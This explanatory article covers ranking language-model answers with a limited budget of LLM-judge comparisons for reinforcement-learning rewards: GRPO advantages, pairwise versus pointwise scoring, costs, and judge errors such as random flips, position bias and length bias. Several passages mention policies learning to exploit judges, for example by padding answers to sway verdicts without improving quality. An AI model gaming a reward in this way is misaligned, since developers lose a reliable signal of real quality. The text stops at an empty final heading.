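# Ranking answers with a limited number of judge comparisons for reinforcement learning rewards

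## What is a judge budget, and why do all-pairs comparisons exhaust it?

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it attempt tasks, rewarding the better attempts, and adjusting its parameters to make such attempts more likely. When a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or a program with a test suite, a short script can compute the reward. Essays, travel itineraries and research reports have no such check, so developers have a judge rate them, usually a second language model but sometimes a person. Each query to the judge is a judge call, and the judge budget is the number of calls a training run can make. Many recent training methods ask the judge to compare answers two at a time. Comparing every pair uses up the budget quickly, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers.

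### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. At each step, the training software draws a batch of prompts and samples several answers to each from the current policy. An answer is everything the judge receives, which for an agent that searches the web or edits files often includes the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final text. The N answers to one prompt form a group. The software turns the judge's verdicts into a reward for every answer, and an update rule uses these rewards to change the policy's parameters slightly. The next step uses new answers from the updated policy. Most methods discard the old verdicts and collect new ones, because the old verdicts are about answers from an earlier version of the policy.

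A widely used update rule is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model. The older method it replaced, proximal policy optimization, needed a second network about as large as the policy to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's own average as the expectation. Each answer then gets an advantage, a number that tells the update how far to raise or lower the answer's probability:

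Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the N rewards in its group. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. Training limits abrupt changes to the policy by capping how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability and by penalizing drift from a reference model.

Under this formula, a reward matters only relative to the others in its group. Adding ten to every reward in a group, or tripling them all, leaves the advantages unchanged, and a group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages in groups with little variation. With a noisy judge, a trivial spread in the rewards can therefore change the policy as much as a real difference in quality.

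### Scores, comparisons and win rates

Pointwise scoring needs only N judge calls for a group of N answers. The judge receives one answer at a time, typically with a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns a number, say from 0 to 10. But the scores tend to bunch together. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes groups in which nearly every score fell between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, and the judge's noise was about as large as the differences between answers.

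In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This seems to suit an update rule that uses only the answers' relative standing. All-pairs comparison, or round-robin, compares every pair in a group of N answers. An answer's win rate is its number of wins, counting a tie as half a win, divided by the N − 1 comparisons it appears in. The win rate can serve directly as the reward.

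Suppose a judge compares all six pairs of four answers, A to D. A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. The win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.373, so A's advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.373, or 1.34. Now suppose one verdict were reversed, so that D beat B.

| Answer | Win rate | Advantage | Win rate if D beats B | Advantage if D beats B |
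|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | +1.34 | 1.00 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.67 | +0.45 | 0.33 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.33 | −0.45 | 0.33 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.00 | −1.34 | 0.33 | −0.58 |

One changed verdict out of six turns B from an answer the update would encourage into one it would discourage. It also raises A's advantage, although none of A's matches changed. (Some implementations divide by N − 1 rather than N inside the standard deviation, which here shrinks every advantage by the same 13 percent.)

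The average win rate is one half in both columns, as it is in any complete round-robin, regardless of how good the answers are. A rising reward curve therefore cannot show that the policy is improving. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about tournament rewards and uses an outside benchmark to measure progress.

Win rates are a plain count. The standard statistical model behind comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength γ and sets the chance that item i beats item j at

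P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ)), where u = log γ.

An answer with three times its opponent's strength wins 75 percent of the time. The second form is the logistic function of the difference in log-strengths, so adding a constant to every u changes nothing. The model is interesting for a tight budget because it has few parameters. As *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out, a table of win probabilities for n items has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, while the model needs only n − 1 numbers. For a group of eight, seven numbers fix all 28 probabilities. If the model holds, much of a round-robin is redundant, because results between A and B and between B and C also give information about A and C. The model assumes that the items have one consistent order, so it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.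 In the altered example above, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. A single noisy verdict can produce such a circle by accident, but if the judge really holds those preferences, no set of strengths can reproduce them.

### The arithmetic of all pairs

A group of N answers contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Language-model judges often favour an answer because it comes first or second, and the usual remedy is to ask about each pair twice with the order swapped, which doubles the number of comparisons to N(N − 1). The last column of the table below shows this number multiplied by 7,680, the number of groups in a training run from *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that used 16 prompts per step for 480 steps.

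| Group size | Pointwise calls | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders | Both orders, 7,680 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 430,080 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 | 1,843,200 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 992 | 7,618,560 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 | 30,965,760 |

Nor are the larger groups fanciful: *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, which was affordable because a trained reward model scored each one separately.

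The number of calls understates how much more judge input all-pairs comparison needs than pointwise scoring, because each pairwise call includes two answers. In a round-robin, the judge's input contains every answer N − 1 times instead of once. For groups of eight, that means three and a half times as many calls but about seven times as much answer text. Measured token counts are close to this. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on ordinary chat prompts with groups of eight answers. Pointwise scoring used about 1,070 tokens per call and 0.07 billion in total, while one comparison per pair used about 2,408 tokens per call and 0.52 billion in total, roughly eight times as many. Asking about each rubric criterion in a separate call raised the count to 112 calls per group and the total to 2 billion tokens. *RankBuffer* (2026), which trained the same model with 20 prompts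 per step for 200 steps, reports 25.0 million judge tokens for pointwise GRPO and 188.3 million for all pairs, a ratio of 7.5.

Half a billion tokens from a small judge is a manageable expense, and a lab might reasonably pay it for short answers in groups of eight. The expense becomes hard to manage when the answers are long.

### Long transcripts and waiting time

The coding-agent transcripts in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) have a median length of 36,000 tokens. If a judge reads them whole, one comparison takes 72,000 input tokens. A round-robin of eight transcripts takes about 2 million, or 4 million if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Judging both orders for all 7,680 groups in the run above would take about 31 billion tokens, sixty times what the chat answers needed.

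Some pairs of transcripts would not fit in a judge's context window. *IdeaTrail* (2026) describes 1,170 transcripts of research agents, 98.5 percent of which exceed 64,000 tokens once tool outputs and formatting are counted, so almost any two would overflow a window of 128,000 tokens. Developers can trim the transcripts. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, for example, receives the reasoning, tool calls and final answer but not the tools' output. Trimming may also help when the full transcripts would fit. *SeekJudge* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through screenshots, found that adding more screenshots from the same transcript made a model worse at reading the decisive one. A comparison involves two transcripts, but even for a single transcript with 52 screenshots, one existing judge needed a request of about 80,000 tokens. A design that first locates the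 relevant evidence needed about 12,000.

Judging also delays training, because a policy update cannot start until the rewards are in, and expensive processors may sit idle in the meantime. In the *SeekJudge* experiments, a round of interaction took 58.5 seconds, including 18.3 seconds of overhead, mostly spent waiting for judgments. Starting to judge each transcript while the agent was still producing it cut the overhead to 7.9 seconds. Pairwise judging benefits less from this approach, because a comparison of finished answers cannot start until the slower one is done.

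A judge increases the computation needed for training even when it makes no comparisons. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), adding a judge to the training of a search agent lengthened the run from 8.8 to 11.7 hours and raised the number of processors from four to five, a 66 percent increase in processor-hours.

The number of judge calls is a poor predictor of delay. Yang and colleagues trained agents to write research reports, with responses of up to 18,000 tokens, and timed several reward designs. Pointwise methods averaged 11.48 hours, while all-pairs comparison took 88.59 hours. A single knockout tournament took 59.65 hours, despite using only 7 calls per prompt. *RankBuffer* points out that a tournament's rounds must run one after another, whereas pointwise scores can all be requested at once. This explains only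 part of the delay, because all-pairs comparisons can also be requested at once, and that design was the slowest. The timings cover whole training runs, and policies trained on different rewards may well write answers of different lengths, so the timings cannot isolate how long the judging took.

### Three ways to spend less

An obvious way to reduce the number of comparisons is to use smaller groups. Zhang and colleagues call all-pairs comparison intractable for online training with large groups. For research tasks, they halved their group size from 16 to 8 and also halved the number of prompts per step. But a smaller group is less likely to include an unusually good answer, and in their travel-planning tests the policy improved steadily as group size increased from 2 to 16. Once the group size is set, the remaining decisions about how to use the budget are which prompts to judge, which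 pairs to compare within each group, and how often to repeat a comparison.

Judge comparisons are more useful for some prompts than for others. If eight answers to a prompt are equally good, a judge that must always pick a winner will still produce wins and losses. GRPO will turn that noise into advantages as large as those from real differences in quality, so these comparisons use up the budget and also harm training.

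Choosing which pairs to compare can reduce judge calls the most. A scheme can fix the pairs in advance, for instance by comparing every answer with a single reference answer, called an anchor. It can also draw pairs at random, or use earlier results to pick the next pair, as a knockout tournament does when it matches winners with winners. A full ranking of N answers takes at least N − 1 comparisons, because a chain of comparisons must link every answer to every other. Some methods use fewer. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) randomly splits the group into separate pairs and judges each pair in both orders. Eight answers form four pairs and take eight calls, the same number as pointwise scoring. But each answer meets only one opponent, so the second-best answer loses if it is paired with the best.

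Repeated comparisons are the least straightforward use of the budget. Many of these judges run with randomness switched off, so they should return the same verdict, right or wrong, when given an identical question again. Swapping the order of the answers does change the question. In the random-pairs scheme, the second call works as a filter, and tied answers drop out of the update.

The number of prompts, the number of pairs judged per prompt, and whether each pair is judged in both orders all affect the same budget. With groups of eight answers, 448 calls per step can cover 16 prompts with every pair judged once, 8 prompts with every pair judged in both orders, or 56 prompts with four random pairs each, judged in both orders. The last option requires the policy to generate 448 answers, compared with 128 for the first, which may take more compute than is saved by judging fewer pairs per prompt.

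Any scheme that uses fewer comparisons than the full round-robin raises two questions. The first is whether its reward is still good enough to train on. The reward doesn't have to reproduce the round-robin's ranking, because training can work with some answers misplaced as long as the advantages push the policy, on average, towards better ones. The second is whether the scheme is easier to exploit. An exploit is a feature of answers, such as length, that raises the judge's verdict without raising quality, and training will reinforce any exploit that increases the reward. In an adaptive scheme, an early verdict also determines which opponents an answer meets next and how many matches it plays, so a feature that sways one comparison could raise the reward more than it would in a round-robin.

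## Is a comparison worth more than a score?

The extra judge calls that all-pairs comparison needs are worthwhile only if comparisons give the policy a better reward than pointwise scores do. The usual argument that they do starts from the fact that pointwise scores bunch together.

### Bunched scores and magnified noise

Zhang and colleagues trace the bunching to training. As the policy improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike, and a judge that sees them one at a time gives nearly all of them the same high score. The noise in the scores remains, and GRPO magnifies it by dividing by the group's small standard deviation. The table below shows this for an invented group of eight answers. A judge scores the group twice, and no score changes by more than 0.03 between the rounds.

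| Answer | Score, round 1 | Advantage | Score, round 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | −1.57 | 0.85 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.84 | −0.67 | 0.83 | −1.67 |
| C | 0.84 | −0.67 | 0.86 | +0.33 |
| D | 0.85 | −0.22 | 0.85 | −0.33 |
| E | 0.86 | +0.22 | 0.84 | −1.00 |
| F | 0.86 | +0.22 | 0.88 | +1.67 |
| G | 0.87 | +0.67 | 0.86 | +0.33 |
| H | 0.90 | +2.01 | 0.87 | +1.00 |

In round 1 the standard deviation is 0.022, so GRPO multiplies each answer's distance from the mean by about 45. H scores 0.045 above the mean and gets an advantage of +2.01. In round 2, the advantages of C and E change sign, and B's penalty more than doubles although its score falls by only 0.01.

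*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each reward as r = f + ε, where f is the answer's true quality and ε is noise with variance τ². The variance of the group's rewards is then roughly Var(f) + τ². The round 1 scores have a variance of 0.0005. If the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, τ² is 0.0004, and noise accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the advantages.

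One fix is to leave out the division. Li and colleagues did this when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat prompts with a pointwise reward model. The policy's win rate rose from 48.7 to 52.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on the creative-writing part of another benchmark, Arena-Hard. The change made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, which fits noise being the cause. Leaving out the division requires no judge calls and makes the updates from bunched groups smaller, but C and E would still change sign between the two rounds.

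*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a remedy for image generation that takes more computation, replacing the scores with win rates from comparing every pair of images. On the paper's test of how well images follow a prompt, the resulting model scored 69.46, compared with 63.62 with the best pointwise reward and 61.30 before training. Part of the gain may come from the judge rather than the pairwise format, because the pairwise judge was a reasoning model and the pointwise judges were not.

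GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so it rescales the spread between 0 and 1 that Wang and colleagues count as a benefit of win rates. If a judge puts eight answers in a consistent order, the win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh, and the top answer's advantage is 1.53 whether the answers differ greatly or hardly at all. A developer who only wants to discard the size of the gaps can instead rank N pointwise scores and use the ranks as rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO that does this. Ranking cannot correct a score that puts an answer in the wrong place, so the case for using comparisons depends on whether they order the answers more accurately than scores do.

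### Which format orders answers better?

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested judges on best-of-N selection, in which a judge picks one answer out of N. The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Each Q is the average quality, according to reference labels, of the answers that one selection method picks. If random picks average 0.60, the best answers average 0.80, and the judge's picks average 0.65, recovery is 25 percent.

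In the main test, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. Recovery was only 21.0 percent. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the pairs tied. Landesberg then compared the formats on 7,000 pairs of answers, and later ran a stricter audit with four answers per prompt. The table gives recovery in each test.

| Test | Judge | Pointwise scores | All pairs | Four of the six pairs |
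|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% | n/a |
| Best of 4, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| Best of 4, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

With two answers, comparison nearly tripled recovery, mainly by breaking ties. The tie rate fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent. When the scores tied but the reference labels ranked one answer higher, GPT-5 almost always picked a winner by comparing the two directly, and 78.5 percent of those choices were right. The 61.2 percent figure is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

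With four answers, pointwise scoring won with both judges and used less than half the tokens needed to compare all six pairs (199,087 against 478,549 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 180,389 against 370,950 for GPT-5). Landesberg describes the four-pair condition as token-matched to pointwise scoring, but it matches only the number of calls. At the average number of tokens per comparison, four pairs would take about 319,000 tokens with GPT-4.1-mini, 60 percent more than pointwise scoring. Pointwise scoring therefore beat the four-pair condition while using fewer tokens.

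These results are a reason not to assume that comparisons always help, but they come from 140 prompts and have no confidence intervals. With both judges, four pairs did better than all six. Extra verdicts from a judge that is right more often than wrong should not normally make the choice worse, so chance probably explains some of the differences. GPT-5's scores also recovered 21.0 percent in one best-of-4 test and 79.8 percent in the other, so the tests must differ in more than the judging format. In another best-of-4 analysis, of 3,741 prompts, Landesberg counted wins over the available comparisons, and recovery rose from 20.7 to 51.3 percent. Almost none of those prompts had all six pairs, so that result is also exploratory.

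Most of Landesberg's answers came from several models or system prompts, whereas a GRPO group comes from a single policy. One small pilot matched the GRPO setting, with four answers from one model for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini's scores tied on 69.4 percent of pairs and recovered just 2.2 percent. The recovery figure is imprecise because there were so few prompts, but it suggests that pointwise scoring can be close to useless when the answers come from a single policy, as they do in GRPO training. The pilot did not include comparisons.

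Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested the formats on LunarLander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to come to rest on a landing pad and the simulator supplies the right answer. Two Gemini models judged 2,046 written descriptions of flights, in groups that each covered the same stage of flight. They did this in three ways: scoring each description from 0 to 10, comparing two at a time, and ranking a whole group in one call. The table shows how often each format agreed with the simulator's reward about which of two flights went better, with a tie counting as half right.

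| Judge | Scoring each | Comparing two | Ranking the group | Ties in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50% |

Both forms of comparison beat scoring by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the gap was wider for the stronger model. Flash was slightly more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking but slightly less accurate at scoring, because its scores often tied, with 731 descriptions given a 9 and 274 given a 0. Ties explain only part of the gap between Flash's scoring and its ranking. If half of its pairs tied and its overall scoring accuracy was 55.3 percent, it was right on about 61 percent of the pairs its scores separated, compared with 66 percent for its rankings, which almost never tied.

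Even 66 percent looks poor when guessing would give 50. Some of the shortfall comes from the simulator's reward, which gives no landing bonus to a craft standing on the pad with its engines still firing slightly. The judges' instructions did not mention this rule. The rankings were essentially always right when only one of the two flights crashed, but every format was close to guessing when the flights were nearly equal.

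### Ranking several answers in one call

Yu's ranking format did almost as well as direct comparison with far fewer judge calls. One call that ranks eight answers orders all 28 pairs, and the judge's input contains each answer only once, as in pointwise scoring. Adding a second call with the answers in a different order raises the total input to 16 answer texts, compared with 56 for a round-robin in one order. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a judge built for this format. It scores and ranks ten answers in one call, where comparing every pair would take 45.

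*Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025) compares two ways of ranking 15 test cases from an engineering task. Ranking them all in one call took 98 seconds and $0.02, while comparing all 105 pairs took 2,545 seconds and $0.47. The two rankings agreed with the reference about equally well, with correlations of 0.864 and 0.854. The test cases were selected to expose errors, so they may have been easier to tell apart than answers from one policy.

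In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies with all three kinds of reward, using the same judge, Qwen3-32B, for each. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of the format more clearly than one that also changes the judge. They trained one model with GRPO and a smaller one with a related method, GSPO, on 1,000 chat prompts.

| Policy and reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | WritingBench |
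|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, pointwise | 48.4 | 7.93 | 7.39 | 8.12 |
| Qwen3-14B, one-call ranking | 49.4 | 7.33 | 7.44 | 8.24 |
| Qwen3-14B, all pairs | 51.6 | 7.58 | 7.10 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, pointwise | 50.2 | 7.32 | 6.43 | 7.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, one-call ranking | 50.8 | 7.38 | 6.61 | 8.11 |
| Qwen3-8B, all pairs | 51.9 | 6.89 | 6.66 | 8.39 |

All-pairs rewards produced the best policies on Arena-Hard and WritingBench. One-call ranking achieved roughly a third to a half of their improvement over pointwise scores, but its benefit on Arena-Hard could be chance because the figures there have margins of error of about one point. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, all-pairs rewards did worse than pointwise scores for both models. Overall, the results modestly favour comparisons. Agents trained on tournament rankings also beat pointwise baselines in Zhang and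 colleagues' experiments.

In one-call ranking, if the judge misreads an answer, the mistake affects every pair that includes that answer. The output is a single consistent order, so there are no circular preferences to reveal the problem. One-call ranking also requires a judge with a very large context window when the answers are long. For example, eight coding transcripts of 36,000 tokens each make a prompt of 288,000 tokens.

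### Comparisons that improve a pointwise judge

A developer can also train the judge on comparisons and then have it score answers one at a time. *Think Before You Score* (2026) does this for image generation. It gives cost as one reason and adds that a reward based on only a few comparisons depends on which other answers were used in them. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) creates the pairs by writing, for each answer in the judge's training data, a second answer that deserves the opposite verdict. The resulting small judge scores only single answers, but it beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best untuned frontier model in the test, by 11.8 points.

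The strongest evidence for this approach comes from *IRPM* (2026), in which Song, Xie and colleagues trained a pointwise judge on about 21,000 human preferences between pairs of answers, then used it to train Qwen2.5-7B. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9 to 54.0 percent. This beat the result with RRM, a pairwise judge that needed 32 comparisons per prompt, while the pointwise judge needed 8 scores. Averaging four scores per answer, which also takes 32 calls per prompt, raised accuracy to 56.6 percent, above the result with a second pairwise judge, RM-R1. The judges differ in their training as well as their format, and multiple-choice questions poorly represent tasks such as writing essays or travel plans. Still, a policy trained on scores can match one trained on comparisons when the pointwise judge is good.

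In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policy training took about six times longer with a pairwise judge than with a pointwise one on the same computing resources. In both formats, policies did well under a stronger reference judge if the training judge reasoned before its verdict, and learned severe exploits if it did not.

### When comparisons are worth buying

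A round-robin of eight answers should be compared with seven scores per answer, since the judge reads the same amount of answer text in both. Averaging repeated scores breaks ties and reduces random noise, as long as the judge runs with some randomness. For Song and colleagues' largest judge, averaging eight scores cut the tie rate from 8.2 to 0.47 percent and raised accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2 to 81.4 percent. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found a smaller gain, from 48.4 to 51.4 percent, for five scores per answer. Repeating the scores only for the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, achieved most of that gain, reaching 51.0 percent with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

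Comparisons are most useful when answers differ by a moderate amount, so that they tie on scores but the judge can still tell them apart side by side. If the differences are large, the judge's scores already differ. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main test, recovery from GPT-5's scores rose from 21.0 to 67.2 percent. Comparisons become less accurate as the differences shrink, and are little better than guesses if the answers are almost equal. In Landesberg's pairs, their accuracy fell from 94.1 percent where the gap in quality was large to 66.3 percent where it was small. Since a policy's answers tend to grow more alike during training, comparisons may be unnecessary at the start of a run, helpful in the middle and uninformative near the end.

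A judge's accuracy therefore has to be measured on pairs that the current policy produces. When Yu tried to train a policy to land a craft on the left half of a pad, the judge picked the left landing in 98 percent of left-right pairs tested before training. Yet in the first trial, every flight in all five runs crashed. Early in training, almost every pair consisted of two crashes, and the descriptions left out details such as speed that would have shown which was closer to a landing. With fuller descriptions, all five runs learned to prefer the left side, but only 27 percent of flights landed, compared with 92 percent when the simulator supplied the comparisons. The judge was still right on only 53 percent of pairs of nearly equal crashes. A check on such pairs should also test whether irrelevant features such as length sway the judge, because they sway some judges more when comparing than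 when scoring.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice between comparisons and scores. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery from pointwise scores alone ranged from 18.6 percent with Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4 percent with GPT-5.2. A developer may be able to get one score per answer from a much better judge for the price of a round-robin with a weak one.

When answers are short, a judge can rank them all in one call instead of comparing every pair in a round-robin. This may not be possible with long transcripts, which would leave only pairwise comparisons, and those take more calls. Landesberg's chat answers and Yu's flight descriptions were short, so their results don't show whether a judge is as accurate when comparing two long transcripts as when comparing two short texts.

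## What errors do judges make, and which can extra calls remove?

A judge that gets 30 percent of comparisons wrong can make several kinds of error, and extra calls help with only some of them. A random flip is a wrong verdict that might come out right if the judge were asked the same question again, while a persistent error is one that the judge repeats. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. A preference cycle is a set of verdicts that contradict one another, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. These categories overlap, since any of the first three can produce a cycle.

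### Random flips

Measuring random flips requires no correct answers. A developer asks the judge the same question many times, with the two answers in the same order, and records how often the verdict departs from the majority. The remedy is a majority vote. Suppose the judge is right with probability q on every call and the calls are independent. A majority of three is right if all three calls are right or exactly two are:

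P(majority of three is right) = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If each call is right with probability q = 0.7, independently of the others, a majority of three calls is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4 percent. A majority of five is right 83.7 percent of the time, so the first two extra calls add 8.4 percentage points and the next two add 5.3.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often a judge's verdict changes when it repeats a comparison. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate, meaning the share of verdicts that differed from the most common verdict for their question, averaged 13.6 percent. The median was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, but each judge had flip rates above 20 percent on eight of the 29 questions. The highest rate was 56 percent.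 Rates above 50 percent were possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

The same judges scored every answer 50 times on a ten-point scale. The answers averaged more than 9, and the mean scores of the two answers to a question typically differed by 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. Many questions with tiny gaps had high flip rates. A judge that scores two answers almost equally will often name a winner, but not always the same one. The average scores were steady, but a single score varied between calls with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so one score per answer would not have ranked these pairs reliably either.

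Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers, so the flip rates include some position bias. Setting the judge's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output, cut the flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), turning off sampling lowered accuracy, while the majority verdict from three sampled runs was more accurate on average than a single run.

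In Yagubyan's data, one call matched the majority verdict of all 50 calls 86.6 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent agreement took 11 calls. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority, so a judge that made the same mistake 50 times would score 100 percent.

### Persistent errors

The four invented judges below are all right on 70 percent of single calls. They differ in how their errors are spread across pairs.

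| How often the judge is right | One call | Majority of three | Majority of five | Unlimited calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time on every pair | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 100% |
| 90% on three quarters of pairs, 10% on the rest | 70.0% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 75% |
| Always on 70% of pairs, never on the rest | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70% |
| Always on half of pairs, 40% on the rest | 70.0% | 67.6% | 65.9% | 50% |

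Voting over repeated calls moves the result for each pair towards the verdict the judge usually gives. If the judge is always wrong about a pair, extra calls add nothing. If the judge is wrong slightly more often than right, voting makes the result worse.

Repeating a call cannot reveal persistent errors, because a judge that is always wrong about a pair is as consistent as one that is always right. To detect these errors, a developer needs pairs with known answers. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows what a developer can learn from two independent calls on each such pair. If getting exactly one call right is more than twice as common as getting both wrong, a majority of three must be more accurate overall than one call, however the errors are distributed across pairs. The first judge in the table passes this test, with exactly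 one call right on 42 percent of pairs and both wrong on 9 percent. The second fails, at 18 and 21 percent, but voting still helps it a little, so failing the test does not rule out a gain.

Real judges often resemble the lower rows. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges. They estimated the correlation between a judge's errors on the same pair, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means repeated calls are all right or all wrong. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Their statistical model predicted the accuracy of actual votes to within two points. Under this model, with a correlation of 0.7, a judge with 70 percent accuracy would reach only 70.4 percent with three calls and 70.6 percent with five.

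*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports a similar result for 30 decisions about legal documents. Voting over three identical calls changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 points. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave the same answer all twelve times on every item. Varying the form of the request between calls helped slightly more, raising accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), voting lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the fifth of rubric criteria that it usually got wrong, from 10.5 percent with one vote to 4.4 percent with five.

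A different judge may correct errors that the first one repeats, but judges also share many mistakes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate frontier judges had a correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited panel would be worth fewer than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.0 to 2.5, and that on one dataset the panel beat its best member by only 0.2 points. For so little gain, nine calls per comparison would be a poor use of a training budget. Persistent errors also limit how accurately any sorting algorithm can recover the true order.

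### Position bias

Developers measure position bias by swapping the two answers and asking the judge again. A judge can be very consistent when the order stays the same and still fail this test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero. Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their verdicts, but their choices were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split between the positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 points away. The judge in *MEDit-Bench* (2026), which compared videos edited by people and by AI, gave the same verdict on 83 to 87 percent of repeated comparisons, but the human edit won 55.6 percent of the time when it came first and 20.2 percent when it came second.

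The position that judges favour varies. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 72 percent of questions, and attributes this to a bias towards the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A, so it may have been favouring its own style. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both mostly favoured the second position.

A small addition to the Bradley-Terry model shows why swapping helps. Let b be the bonus an answer gets for coming first. The log-odds that the judge picks A are then

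u_A − u_B + b when A comes first, and u_A − u_B − b when A comes second.

Suppose A's strength is higher than B's by 0.5 and b is 1. A wins 82 percent of the time when placed first and 38 percent when placed second, an average of 60 percent, so the better answer ranks higher. Now suppose B is longer, and the judge's preference for length adds 1 to B's strength in both orders. A's win rates fall to 62 and 18 percent, an average of 40 percent, so the worse answer ranks higher. More swaps would make that result more certain.

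Randomising the order of the answers takes one call per pair, while judging both orders takes two. Randomising stops either answer from having a systematic advantage, but the order can still decide a single comparison. This matters less when each answer has many comparisons. A developer who can make two calls per pair should use opposite orders, because that cancels most of the position bias and averages out some of the random flips in the judge's verdicts.

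Estimates of judges' preference for longer answers depend on the test. For all 21 of Norman and colleagues' judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Yang, Hou and Yang instead added harmless padding to answers, and measured a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and still about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The padding test is more relevant to training, because a policy could learn to exploit the judge by padding its answers.

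### Preference cycles

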